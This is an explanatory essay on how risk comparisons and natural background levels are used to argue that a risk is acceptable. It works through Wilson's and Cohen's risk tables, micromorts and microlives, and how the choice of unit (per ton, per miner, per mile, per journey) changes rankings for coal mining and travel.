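# Risk comparisons and natural background levels as arguments that a risk is acceptable

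## What a risk comparison claims

A risk comparison sets the size of one risk beside the size of another. Usually one is new or disputed, and the other is something people live with every day. For example, the manager of a chemical plant might tell a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous to the neighbours than the drive to the meeting was. Covello, Slovic and Sandman used that example in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (1988), a manual for plant managers published by the US Chemical Manufacturers Association. They meant it as a warning, because they expected such a remark to infuriate the audience.

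People have defended nuclear power, food additives and asbestos with comparisons like this one, and similar comparisons now appear on both sides of the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Taken literally, the manager's remark is about the size of two numbers, but the neighbours are likely to also hear that they ought to put up with the emissions. These two claims need different support, and most of the argument over risk comparisons is about whether the first justifies the second.

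### The terms

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical meanings of "risk", of which engineers mostly use two. One is the probability of an unwanted event. Hansson's example is that smokers may run a risk as high as 50% of shortening their lives. The other, which is standard in professional risk analysis, is the probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. In that sense a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 lives and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 500 are risks of the same size, five lives each. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies that the US National Research Council printed in 1989, uses "hazard" for any activity or technology that produces a risk. Driving, for example, is a hazard that produces a risk of dying on the road this year.

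For worked numbers, Covello and colleagues invented a town called Evanston, with 3,500 residents and a plant that makes ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise surgical instruments. On a worst-case estimate the emissions will cause 0.007 additional cancers in the town over 70 years. Shared among 3,500 people, that is a chance of two in a million for each resident. This is an individual risk: the chance that one specified or typical person dies from a hazard in a given period (in Evanston the harm is cancer rather than death, but the arithmetic is the same). The 0.007 is an expected number of cases, and expected deaths work the same way: multiply the probability of an event by the number it would kill. Nobody gets seven-thousandths of a cancer, of course. The figure means that if about 140 towns had such a plant, one of them might see one extra case. (The manual is careless about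 the period. Its authors introduce the 0.007 as a yearly figure and then, in several of their sample statements, spread it over 70 years, which changes the yearly risk by a factor of 70.)

Expected deaths don't show whether people die one at a time or all together. Societal risk is the risk of events that kill many people at once, described by how likely each death toll is. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, explains that analysts often draw it as a curve of how likely accidents of each size or worse are in a year. Lathrop also reports that consultants judged a proposed liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California, to be very safe, while allowing that the worst credible accident could kill up to 70,000 people. The political process focused on the 70,000 and ended in a requirement to build away from any city. Suppose the chance of that accident over the terminal's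 working life were one in ten million (an invented figure, since Lathrop says only that it was extremely low). Expected deaths would then be 0.007, the same number as Evanston's expected cancers, but the two would be very different societal risks because the terminal accident could kill tens of thousands of people at once.

Natural background is the level of a hazard that exists without the activity under discussion. For radiation it is the dose that people receive from rock, soil and space. *Our Response in the Aftermath of the Great Tohoku-Kanto Earthquake and Tsunami*, a Japanese text from 2011, puts this at 2,400 microsieverts a year, on the authority of the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. (A microsievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the harm it can do to the body.)

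### One table, three uses

In *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) distinguish the modest aim of giving people some perspective on the size of a number from the more ambitious aims of setting priorities among hazards and deciding which risks are acceptable. They also drew up a table that can serve all three aims. It was an exhibit in a mock trial in which volunteers played jurors and a company was accused of exposing a school to unreasonable risk from asbestos insulation.

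| Activity | Lifetime deaths per million people |
|---|---|
| Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years | 88,000 |
| Drinking one diet soft drink with saccharin a day for life | 170 |
| Chest X-rays | 41 |
| Eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day (aflatoxin, a mould poison) | 11 |
| Living in a brick house (radiation) | 4 |
| Attending the school for three years (asbestos) | 0.23 |

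A risk comparison can, first, show how large a risk is. Few parents have any feel for a risk of 0.23 in a million. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, a chapter in the plant managers' manual, notes that most people know how long three feet is but hardly anyone knows how risky a lifetime risk of 0.047 is. The table shows that the asbestos risk is about a seventeenth of the risk from living in a brick house, which may be all a parent wanted to know. Smith (2007), in *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk*, made comparisons for much the same reason, to put radiation in the context of more common dangers. Smith concluded that the Chernobyl reactor accident may have left exposed populations with a mortality risk no higher than that from air pollution or passive smoking.

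A health department with limited money could use the same rows to rank hazards. On these figures, keeping one person from twenty years of smoking averts as many expected deaths as removing the asbestos for about 380,000 pupils. That would be a reason to spend the next dollar on preventing smoking, if that spending worked. But the table does not include the cost of reducing each hazard or the number of people exposed to it. Peanut butter's risk of eleven in a million is far smaller than smoking's, but if twenty million people ate that much peanut butter, 220 of them would die of it.

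In the mock trial, the company used the table to argue that the asbestos risk was acceptable. Its expert witness, a fictitious Dr. Davis, observed that this risk was a very small fraction of the risk from diet sodas or even peanut butter, and concluded that there was no cause for concern about anyone, including the Davis family, attending the school. Davis read the comparison from the table but added the conclusion, which the table does not contain.

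A speaker can mean one of these things and an audience hear another. Companies mostly offer comparisons to reassure, and their neighbours know it. So Covello and colleagues advise a manager who insists on comparing emissions with lightning or driving to say outright that the purpose is "only to put the size of the risk in context", and to admit that the risks are different in kind. Comparisons can also be used to alarm, and Covello and colleagues advise a company that believes a risk is serious to choose comparisons that show it is. Fischhoff thinks that few risk controversies are only about the size of the risk, and that many are really about who gets the benefits or who holds political power.

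### From "smaller" to "acceptable"

Written out in full, the argument that the neighbours hear in the plant manager's remark goes like this:

1. People accept the risk of driving to a meeting (risk A).
2. The risk from the plant's emissions (risk B) is smaller than risk A.
3. If people accept one risk, they should accept any smaller one.
4. So people should accept the risk from the emissions.

This is the acceptability argument. Speakers rarely state premise 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it or something like it. It is also the only premise about what people ought to do. We can observe that people drive, and we can check premise 2 by estimating two quantities.

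*Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* rejects the whole argument, but includes a version with a second, more personal conclusion that people who drive or smoke have given up their right to object to the emissions. This conclusion accuses them of inconsistency, so its force depends on who is listening. A neighbour who doesn't drive and has never smoked could dismiss it, but steps 1 to 4 concern people in general and would still apply to that neighbour.

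Premise 2 can be hard to establish. Governments count road deaths, but analysts have to estimate the cancers from a plant like Evanston's because nobody can count them. In one of the manual's sample statements, the state's environmental agency reaches its figure of 0.007 by assuming that every resident breathes the emissions 24 hours a day for 70 years, and by extrapolating from the laboratory mice most likely to develop cancer. The company's own best estimate is 0.001. In another statement, the local branch of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimates 0.07, which is 70 times the company's figure. Hansson argues that for people who have to rely on experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk, and that experts tend to overlook this. A listener who doubts premise 2 for this reason hasn't necessarily misunderstood the arithmetic.

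There is also a form of the argument that appeals to nature instead of to behaviour:

1. Nature already exposes people to a certain amount of a hazard.
2. The activity would add less than that amount.
3. An addition smaller than the natural amount is acceptable.
4. So the activity's addition is acceptable.

A comparison with natural background doesn't require anyone to have accepted the background exposure. It starts from an exposure that people live with, such as radiation from rock and space, which hardly anyone chooses to receive. It also usually compares doses of the same agent, so a speaker can use it without estimating how many people the agent kills.

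The Japanese government made a comparison of this kind after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011. *Our Response in the Aftermath of the Great Tohoku-Kanto Earthquake and Tsunami* reports that the Cabinet Office's website said a person who spent six hours in a place with a radiation level of 100 microsieverts an hour would receive only 600 microsieverts. The text compares this with the 2,400 microsieverts that a person receives from natural sources in a year. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison depends heavily on the six hours. A person who stayed for 24 hours would receive the whole year's natural dose. Covello and colleagues give a gentler example for Evanston, where the manager can say that the plant's risk is about the same as that of spending four hours in Denver, where the altitude brings more radiation, rather than at sea level.

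"Background" here means the level of the hazard, which is easily confused with the ordinary rate of the disease. About 875 of Evanston's 3,500 residents will get cancer at some point anyway, from all causes combined. A high ordinary rate can hide additional cases without making them any fewer. In an example of Hansson's, one chemical raises the frequency of a rare liver cancer among 1,000 people from almost nothing to 0.5%, and another raises lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. Each causes about five extra cases. Doctors could identify the individual victims of the first chemical, but the extra lung cancers would be lost in random variation. So showing that an added hazard's effect is undetectable above the normal disease rate does not show that the hazard is smaller than its natural level, or vice versa.

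Both forms of the argument can also be reversed. The reversed argument is that if people refuse risk A, and risk B is larger, they should refuse risk B too. Someone who wants a technology stopped can therefore use the same table of risks as someone who wants it approved, by comparing the technology with a smaller risk that people already refuse.

### Radiation, windmills and "the kindergarten of risk"

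The earliest advocate of such comparisons whom Slovic and colleagues cite is F. D. Sowby, who published "Radiation and other risks" in *Health Physics* in 1965. They group Sowby with later writers who recommended using comparisons to decide which risks to ignore, which to worry about and how much reduction to seek. People have therefore hoped to guide decisions with risk comparisons for about as long as they have used them to explain numbers.

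The idea reached a much larger audience in Britain on 23 November 1978, when the BBC broadcast the Richard Dimbleby Lecture by Lord Rothschild, a zoologist who had run the British government's policy think tank. In *Risk*, the booklet version of the lecture, Rothschild (1978) urged the public to judge the dangers that worried them against a table of other dangers. *The Listener* printed a transcript, and the *Wall Street Journal* reprinted the address the following May.

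One of the lecture's comparisons held that nuclear power was safer than windmills. Phillips (2023), in *20 Million Windmills*, a retelling for the Mills Archive in the style of a newspaper of the time, gives Rothschild's figures as 2.5 to 15 deaths for nuclear power and 230 to 700 for wind. Rothschild conceded that this ran against intuition, but the count included the risks of obtaining and fabricating the materials, as well as the danger of standing under a blade. In a companion piece, Katie Dawson recounts the reply that Peter Musgrove, an engineer at the University of Reading, sent to *The Times*. The calculation assumed 1,000 tonnes of material for each megawatt-year of output, a figure from Herbert Inhaber of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board. Musgrove wrote that current designs needed about 10, so Rothschild had overstated the risk of windmills roughly a hundredfold. Dividing 230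 to 700 by 100 gives 2.3 to 7 deaths, which is no worse than the nuclear range. If Musgrove was right about the tonnage, premise 2 was false, and the argument failed without any philosophical objection.

A *Nature* editorial on the lecture, "Rothschild's numerate arrogance", objected to the whole approach and called such comparisons "the kindergarten of risk", as quoted by Slovic and colleagues. Even so, Richard Wilson published much-cited tables of risk comparisons in 1979, as did Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee. In 1981 Lathrop gave Rothschild as an example of a habit among technical analysts. They assume that the aim is to lose as few lives, or as little life expectancy, as possible. When they see that people and governments do not behave that way, they infer that something is wrong with the people and the governments. Lathrop thought the same evidence could equally well show that the analysts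 had assumed the wrong aim.

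## Tables and ladders of everyday risks

In *Analyzing the daily risks of life* (1979), the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson listed activities and how much of each adds a one-in-a-million chance of death. Regulators already used that figure. Econlib traces the "one in a million" standard to the US Food and Drug Administration, which wanted a number that was practically zero, and notes that each of us has about that chance of dying in any given hour.

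CMA, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, reprinted 23 of Wilson's entries in an appendix to its manual for plant managers. Nine of them are below.

| Activity that adds one chance in a million | Cause of death | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking 1.4 cigarettes | Cancer, heart disease | Death rates of smokers |
| Travelling 10 miles by bicycle | Accident | Counted deaths |
| Travelling 300 miles by car | Accident | Counted deaths |
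| Flying 1,000 miles by jet | Accident | Counted deaths |
| Flying 6,000 miles by jet | Cancer from cosmic radiation | Extrapolation from high doses |
| Living two months in Denver | Cancer from cosmic radiation | Extrapolation from high doses |
| One chest X-ray | Cancer from radiation | Extrapolation from high doses |
| Eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter | Liver cancer from aflatoxin | Extrapolation from high doses |
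| Living five years at the boundary of a nuclear plant | Cancer from radiation | Extrapolation from high doses |

Only five of the 23 entries are accidents, and most of the others are cancers that nobody has observed at the doses in question. The list gives both kinds of figure in the same form, so a reader can't tell from the numbers that the figure for crashing in a jet is much more reliable than the figure for getting cancer from flying in one.

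The Denver entry is an extrapolated figure, and *Radiation Pollution and Cancer* (Cohen, 1982) gives the numbers needed to reconstruct it. Scientific committees had estimated that each millirem of radiation (10 microsieverts) carries a one-in-8-million chance of a fatal cancer. The average American received about 100 millirem a year from natural sources, and people in Colorado received at least 50 more. Two months of that excess is about 8 millirem, which gives a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer.

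The estimate of risk per millirem comes from people who received far larger doses. One group was 24,000 survivors of the atomic bombs, who received 130,000 millirem on average, or about 16,000 times the Denver dose. To estimate the risk of small doses from such data, analysts use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is harmless. The committees thought this model more likely to overstate the risk of small doses than to understate it.

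Wilson wanted the list to give a sense of scale, but also wanted regulators to treat environmental hazards consistently. Wilson's *Regulating Environmental Hazards* starts from the question of what speed is safe for a car. A car moving at one mile an hour can kill someone by pinning them to a wall, so no speed above zero is absolutely safe, and people give up some safety to travel faster. If the same is true of drinking water and radiation, "is it safe?" has no yes-or-no answer, and a regulator has to ask how large the risk is and how it compares with others.

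Wilson and Edmund Crouch built this into a general method in the book *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982), and returned to risk comparison in *Science* in 1987. They recognized that the choice of measure can make a technology look more or less risky, and *Science, Values, & Risk* borrows an example of this from them. But premise 3 of the acceptability argument also requires consistency, and a list of equal risks is a convenient way to show that people are inconsistent.

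### From a death rate to days of life

Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, preferred a different unit, loss of life expectancy, which is the average time by which a hazard shortens life across a stated population. In *Catalog of risks*, Cohen and Lee (1979) converted every risk they could find into this unit, from coffee to service in Vietnam.

To make the conversion, an analyst takes each age in turn and multiplies three numbers: the chance of being alive at that age, the chance that the hazard kills during that year, and the years a person of that age could otherwise expect. Adding up the results gives the loss. A shortcut comes close enough for many accidents. Suppose the hazard kills at the same yearly rate *r* at every age, and everyone it spares lives to age *L*. Each person runs the risk for *L* years, and the average victim dies halfway through and loses *L*/2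 years:

loss of life expectancy ≈ *r* × *L* × *L*/2

Wilson and Crouch put US motor vehicle deaths at 240 per million people a year. With *L* at 74 years, roughly American life expectancy at the time, the lifetime chance of dying on the road is 0.00024 × 74, or about 1.8%. Multiplying this by 37 years, half of *L*, gives an average loss of life expectancy of 0.66 years, or 240 days. Cohen and Lee's figure is 207 days.

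With these numbers, one death per million people a year shortens life expectancy by almost exactly one day, which makes the catalog easy to check. Fires kill 28 per million a year, and Cohen and Lee put the loss of life expectancy at 27 days. Falls kill 62 per million, but the loss is only 39 days because many of the victims are old and had few years left to lose. Drowning kills 36 per million and the loss is 41 days, so it ranks above falls when risks are measured in days lost instead of deaths.

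Smoking and overeating don't produce a separate class of deaths to count, so epidemiologists instead estimate how much each habit multiplies a person's risk of dying. Understanding Uncertainty, a University of Cambridge website, gives an approximation for converting this multiplier into years of life lost. An adult's yearly risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age, so a habit that multiplies the risk by 1.09 has about the same effect as being one year older. Multiplying the risk by λ throughout life shortens life expectancy by about 11 × ln(λ) years. Being 5 kg overweight multiplies a man's risk by about 1.09 and reduces his life expectancy by 0.95 years.

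Cohen published an updated catalog in 1991 and summarised it in *How To Rank Risks* (2002), an article for the American Council on Science and Health.

| Hazard | Cohen and Lee, 1979 (days lost) | Cohen, 1991 (days lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes (men) | 2,250 | 2,400 |
| Heart disease | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| Cancer | 980 | 1,240 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 207 | over 180 |
| Radon in homes | not listed | 25 |
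| Other natural radiation | 8 | 10 |
| Medical X-rays | 6 | 10 |
| Nuclear power | 0.02 or 2 (reactor accidents only) | 0.04 (all releases) |

The two figures for nuclear power in 1979 assume that all US electricity is nuclear. The lower one comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the higher one from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a leading critic of the industry.

Some of the largest losses in these catalogs may not be caused by the risk they are listed under. Cohen gives five years of life lost for remaining single and nine for living in poverty, but the groups being compared also differ in other ways. CMA makes this point about coal miners, who lose 1,100 days in Cohen and Lee's table. Accidents and lung disease presumably explain some of that loss, but miners' smoking, diet and access to doctors may explain part of it too.

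### Cohen's case for nuclear power

Cohen was open about the catalog's purpose. In *Nuclear Power*, he recalls giving about forty public lectures a year for a while and counting *New York Times* index entries for 1974 to 1978. He found 120 entries on motor vehicle accidents, which killed 50,000 Americans a year, and 200 on radiation accidents, which killed nobody.

The comparison appears in Cohen's book *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), in a passage that the blog post *Bernard L. Cohen* (2008) reprints. On the NRC's estimate, reactor accidents in an all-nuclear United States would shorten the average person's life by 18 minutes. Routine releases would shorten it by another 37. Cohen equates the total of 55 minutes with the risk to a regular smoker of one extra cigarette every 15 years, or with the risk of raising the speed limit from 55 miles per hour to 55.006. The cigarette figure is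 about right. One every 15 years adds up to three or four over a smoking life, or about 15 minutes lost per cigarette, and Understanding Uncertainty later derived 11 to 15 minutes per cigarette from studies of smokers.

Cohen insisted that there was no personal opinion in any of this, only mathematics that no one could question. The mathematics is indeed simple, but the accident figure depends on an estimate of something that had hardly ever happened. The NRC expected one meltdown in every 20,000 years of plant operation, with 400 deaths on average, which comes to 0.02 deaths per plant-year. The UCS expected one in every 2,000 years, with 5,000 deaths. Multiplied together, the two disagreements make the UCS risk more than a hundred times larger. In 1982 Cohen thought the UCS frequency too pessimistic, partly because there had never been a meltdown. Engineers who later examined the reactor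 at Three Mile Island found that about half its core had melted in 1979. (The containment building held, as Cohen had said it would in most meltdowns.)

To Cohen's credit, the comparisons always include the UCS figure, and the ranking mostly holds when it is used. On this estimate from the critics, people in an all-nuclear country would each lose 1.5 days of life expectancy, compared with about 180 days from cars. The UCS estimate is 2.4 deaths per plant-year, while Cohen estimates that air pollution from a coal plant causes 20.

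Cohen goes much further in the policy conclusions of 1982, stating that nuclear power is safer than any alternative and that every coal plant built in its place condemns many hundreds of people to premature death. Cohen also considers solar power more dangerous than nuclear, because making the steel, cement and glass for it would take about 3% as much coal as burning coal for the same energy. Even conserving energy could be dangerous, in Cohen's view, because it might reduce wealth, and well-to-do Americans lived about four years longer than poor ones. Cohen blames the news media for the public's failure to understand these risks.

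These conclusions vary widely in quality. The one about coal compares two ways of making the same electricity, so a country that needs the electricity does face that choice. The one about conservation is much weaker, because it assumes that energy use might determine the whole gap in lifespan between rich and poor. Cohen also credits each plant-year of nuclear power with saving 500 lives, because miners remove uranium that erosion would eventually have brought to the surface, where it would have given off radon. This is by far the largest number in Cohen's table of nuclear and coal deaths, and most of those lives are in the very distant future.

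The comparisons with cigarettes and speed limits are meant to show that the risk of nuclear power is acceptable because it is too small to worry about. They don't involve a choice between ways of making electricity. In text reproduced in the US Nuclear Energy Foundation's *Energy related disasters and loss of life expectancy*, Cohen writes that these comparisons were enough to establish that nuclear power is "acceptably safe with lots of room to spare".

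### How a ladder is built

A risk ladder is a chart that lists hazards in order of size so that readers can compare a new one with them. Its designer has to choose a unit, familiar hazards for the rungs, and a scale. The scale is hard to choose because the hazards differ so much. In Cohen's 1991 catalog, being an alcoholic shortens life expectancy by 12 years and nuclear power by 0.04 days, a ratio of about 110,000. On a linear scale, if the bar for alcoholism were a metre long, the bar for nuclear power would be about a hundredth of a millimetre.

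Cohen's chart divides the hazards into three groups, each with its own scale. The top group shows the hazards that take years off a life, such as smoking, poverty and heart disease, and ends with motor vehicle accidents. Motor vehicle accidents appear again at the head of the middle group, where every bar is magnified 20 times. The middle group ends with bicycles, which also head the bottom group, where the bars are magnified another 50 times. The bars in the bottom group are therefore 1,000 times as long as they would be on the top group's scale.

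Cohen writes that a rational society would give the hazards in the bottom group little consideration, and that the chart shows that the perceived risk of nuclear power is inflated a thousandfold. But the article reports no measurement of perceived risk, and the only factor of 1,000 it explains is the chart's magnification.

Choosing whose risk to plot matters as much as the scale. Cohen's chart mixes averages over the whole population (marked with asterisks) with averages over the people who take part in an activity. CMA warns that a hazard looks worse when a table counts only the most exposed people. In an example from its appendix, tornadoes kill about 0.4 people per million a year across the United States but 2.2 per million in the Midwest, so the same storms could appear on two rungs more than a factor of five apart. Averages also hide differences between occasions. According to CMA,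 speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket.

CMA distrusted such tables enough to print a warning under each one that using it for comparisons "can damage your credibility". It also observed that most of them had been "developed to make a particular point", and that people tend to drop the qualifications each time they copy a figure. Training and teaching materials have reused Cohen and Lee's 1979 figures. The US Department of Energy's handbook *General Employee Radiological Training* (1998) gives instructors a table of days lost with the same 2,250 days for smoking and 1,100 for coal mining. King's College London's teaching page *Concepts of Risk* still lists 207 days for motor vehicles, beside 10 days for receiving a millisievert (1,000 microsieverts) of radiation every year for life. Comparing those 10 days with the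 figures for smoking or driving gives a radiation worker some idea of the size of the risk, but does not show whether it is reasonable for an employer to ask the worker to accept it.

### Micromorts and microlives

Wilson's one-in-a-million chance of death is now called a micromort. Ronald Howard, an American decision analyst, coined the term in 1980, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*, though other writers date it to the 1970s. Howard was more concerned than Wilson or Cohen with individuals' own decisions. In *On fates comparable to death*, Howard (1984) added a matching unit for disability so that individuals could make consistent decisions about the dangers they face. A person can use micromorts to decide whether a hang-gliding trip is worth the risk without concluding anything about what risks other people should accept.

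The statistician David Spiegelhalter took up the unit in Britain. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, give a general anaesthetic 10 micromorts, the same as riding 60 miles on a motorbike. They also calculate that external causes such as accidents, murders and suicides, which killed 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales in 2008, amount to about one micromort per person per day. They describe this as a ration of risk that people use up each day without undue worry. They point out that the unit means little without a measure of exposure, such as a mile, an operation or a night in hospital.

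Micromorts suit risks of sudden death. Spiegelhalter and Pearson compare each one to a ticket in a million-ticket lottery in which the winner dies. Someone who survives a motorbike ride can throw the ticket away and start the next day with none, but a smoker has to keep every ticket for a draw that goes on for decades. It is therefore misleading to say that 1.4 cigarettes and 300 miles of driving carry the same risk, even if the probabilities are right. The driver could die that day at 25, while the smoker's extra chance of death falls mostly in middle or old age, when fewer years of life remain.

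*Using speed of ageing and “microlives” to communicate the effects of lifetime habits and environment* (Spiegelhalter, 2012) proposed the microlife, half an hour of life expectancy, as a unit for slow hazards. A 22-year-old man in Britain could expect to live about 57 more years, or a million half-hours. For him, a micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) therefore takes away about one microlife on average. An older person might lose only 15 minutes from the same risk. Smoking two cigarettes takes away one microlife, so someone who smokes 20 a day loses ten microlives a day and in effect ages 29 hours in every 24.

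Like Cohen's days of lost life expectancy, microlives are averages over many people and a lifetime of habit. Understanding Uncertainty notes that nobody can say what two cigarettes would do to a person who then stopped.

### Wilson's entries against later figures

Wilson's entry for cars has changed the most. The Sightline Institute, a Seattle think tank, reports US rates from the early 2000s of roughly 10 deaths among drivers and passengers per billion kilometres of driving, and 100 per billion kilometres of cycling. Those rates equal 62 miles per micromort by car and 6 by bicycle, compared with Wilson's 300 and 10.

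The figure of 300 miles per micromort was probably wrong from the start, since American roads did not become five times more dangerous after 1979. Wilson and Crouch's own table supports this. Excluding pedestrians, it gives a motor vehicle death rate of 198 per million people a year. At 300 miles per micromort, Americans of all ages would have had to average 59,400 miles a year by road. If the true average was nearer 10,000 miles, the risk was about one micromort per 50 miles. High mileage figures have persisted, however. The blog Schneier on Security (2012) repeated an estimate of 8 micromorts for 3,000 kilometres by car, or about 230 miles per micromort.

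The mistake works against people who use the list to reassure. A plant that adds one micromort is as dangerous as a 300-mile drive on Wilson's figure, but only a 62-mile drive on Sightline's, so correcting the entry makes the plant look safer.

The entries for slow hazards have held up better. Wilson equated one micromort with smoking 1.4 cigarettes. The newer figure is about two, if a microlife is treated as equal to a micromort, which is roughly right for a young adult. Understanding Uncertainty puts a chest X-ray at about two microlives for a middle-aged person, and Wilson put it at one micromort. These X-ray figures are close, but both come from extrapolating in a straight line from much higher doses, so both would be wrong if that extrapolation were wrong.

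## How the choice of unit changes the ranking

Wilson's figure for driving was probably wrong, but a ranking can change even when every figure in it is right. Most risk figures are fractions, and whoever calculates them chooses what to count (deaths, accidents, lost days of life) and what to divide it by (people, miles, hours, tons of coal). Premise 2 of the acceptability argument, that risk B is smaller than risk A, can be true or false depending on these choices.

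### Coal: deaths per ton and deaths per miner

In *Risk/Benefit Analysis*, Wilson and Crouch's graphs show that accidental deaths in coal mining fell per million tons of coal but rose per thousand miners between 1950 and 1970. The table combines figures from Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, with death counts from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*.

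| US coal mining | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 483,000 | 144,000 |
| Coal produced (million tons) | 516 | 603 |
| Deaths | 643 | 260 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.81 |

(Dividing 643 deaths by 516 million tons gives 1.25, not 1.15, so Laird's sources probably count slightly different coal.)

Deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner. New machinery raised output from about 1,100 tons per miner to about 4,200, so deaths per ton fell by almost two-thirds even though the yearly risk of death for each remaining miner rose by about a third.

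The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall, because the 1950 rate was unusually low. In 1951 the rate was 1.78 deaths per thousand miners, almost the same as in 1970. Pooling MSHA's counts over five-year periods gives 1.44 for 1950–54 and 1.76 for 1966–70, a rise of about a fifth. It's safe to say that miners' risk did not fall, so whether mining became safer still depends on which unit is used.

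Wilson and Crouch thought deaths per ton was the better measure for the nation, because the nation needs a certain amount of coal, while a labor leader might care more about deaths per worker. They wanted the analyst to present both and let the decision-maker choose. Laird objects that this description isn't neutral, because it treats the total as the public interest and the miners' own risk as the concern of an interest group. Laird also points out that the method doesn't ensure that an analyst will think of every unit worth presenting.

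Deaths per ton does answer a real question. If the country was going to use 603 million tons anyway, producing them at the 1970 rate instead of the 1950 rate saved about 440 lives a year. But someone deciding whether to stay in the mines would be badly misled by it. The units needn't conflict forever, either. MSHA reports that deaths per 200,000 hours worked fell from about 0.20 in 1970 to 0.059 in 1980, and in 2025 only eight of 62,246 miners died, or 0.13 per thousand. (The agency began counting office workers as miners in 1973, which lowers the rate a little without making anyone safer.)

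### Flying, driving and walking

*UK road safety*, a page from the British road safety charity Brake, gives official death rates per billion miles of 2 for people in cars and 24 for pedestrians. Converting these into rates per journey and per hour requires the average distance and duration of a trip. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2025 introduction and main findings* reports that people in England averaged 841 trips and 5,605 miles in 2025, with 22 minutes per trip for car drivers and 19 minutes per walk. In the department's factsheet, *NTS 2025*, cars account for 58% of trips and 76% of distance, while walking accounts for 29% of trips and 4% of distance. The average car trip is therefore about 8.7 miles and the average walk about 0.9 miles.

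IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that its measure of fatality risk averaged 0.12 per million flights worldwide over five years. The table uses this figure as a passenger's chance of dying and is based on a 1,000-mile flight lasting two and a half hours.

| Deaths per billion | Miles | Journeys | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying (worldwide) | 0.12 | 120 | 48 |
| Car (Great Britain) | 2 | 17 | 48 |
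| Walking (Great Britain) | 24 | 22 | 70 |

Flying is the safest of the three per mile, the most dangerous per journey, and level with driving per hour. Walking is twelve times as dangerous as driving per mile but only slightly more dangerous per journey. The small differences are unreliable because Brake's figure of 2 is rounded and could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The walking figure can also be checked against death counts, without using miles. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* lists 372 pedestrians and 638 car occupants. People make about twice as many trips by car as on foot, so the risk per walk is about 1.2 times the risk per car trip. The Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons* also cautions that the coverage of its casualty rates varies between modes.

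The column to use depends on the decision. For a traveller who has to get from London to Edinburgh, about 400 miles by road, the risk of an average 8.7-mile car trip is irrelevant. The drive carries a risk of about 800 in a billion, compared with 120 in a billion for the flight. On these figures, flying becomes safer than driving at about 60 miles. Someone deciding whether to make a trip at all would want the risk of the whole journey.

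The ranking also depends on which flights are included in the average. MIT News' *Study* reports one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, or 73 per billion. At that rate, flying would be safer than driving per hour but would still rank last per journey. The rate for US airlines is much lower. A May 2026 study from the Boeing Center for Aviation and Aerospace Safety at Embry-Riddle, an American aeronautical university, found US airlines to be the safest form of transport on every measure it considered. AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* gives the study's figure as one death per 97 million boardings, or about 10 per billion.

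The choice of unit also changes how much safer flying appears than driving. AviationPros' *How safe is air travel really* cites a study that found 6.9 deaths per billion miles in cars and other light vehicles, and 1.1 per 100 billion miles on airlines. Driving is therefore more than 600 times as dangerous per mile. But a ten-mile drive carries a risk of 69 in a billion, which is only about seven times the risk of boarding a flight. A speaker who wants to reassure nervous passengers has a reason to prefer the per-mile ratio.

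### Units that rest on false assumptions

Some units are worse than others, whatever one's values. A rate per mile is a good guide to the risk of a single trip only if that risk grows with distance. On the road it roughly does, but Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, shows that in the air it hardly does. Of 15 US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance is nearly the same.

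Barnett, a statistician, compared nine measures of airline safety and preferred the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight dies. The number of accidents, fatal or not, was a poor measure because a plane that runs out of fuel and lands without killing anyone counts the same as a crash that kills everyone aboard. Over twenty years, accidents per departure had a slightly negative correlation (−0.18) with passengers' risk of death, so years with higher accident rates tended, if anything, to be safer for passengers.

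Dividing by the amount of activity can also distort a ranking. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) ranks US airports by how often an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. The big hubs dominate the raw counts, but the fifteen airports most likely to have high rates per takeoff or landing are all smaller fields, led by Joplin, Missouri. The paper calls this ranking partly an artefact. Incursions rise less than proportionally with traffic, so dividing by traffic automatically gives busier airports lower rates.

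### Deaths and years of life

In Cohen and Lee's catalog, falls reduce life expectancy by slightly less than drowning does (39 days versus 41), although they kill about twice as many people. Combining the days lost with the death rates gives the average amount of life each victim lost.

A table in CMA's appendix puts the yearly death rate from falls at 74 per million, which gives a 0.55% chance of dying from a fall over a life of 74 years. Dividing 39 days by 0.55% gives about 7,100 days, so the average victim of a fall lost nearly 20 years. The same calculation for drowning gives 41 years. Falls killed twice as many people as drowning, but each victim lost about half as many years, so the total number of years lost was roughly the same.

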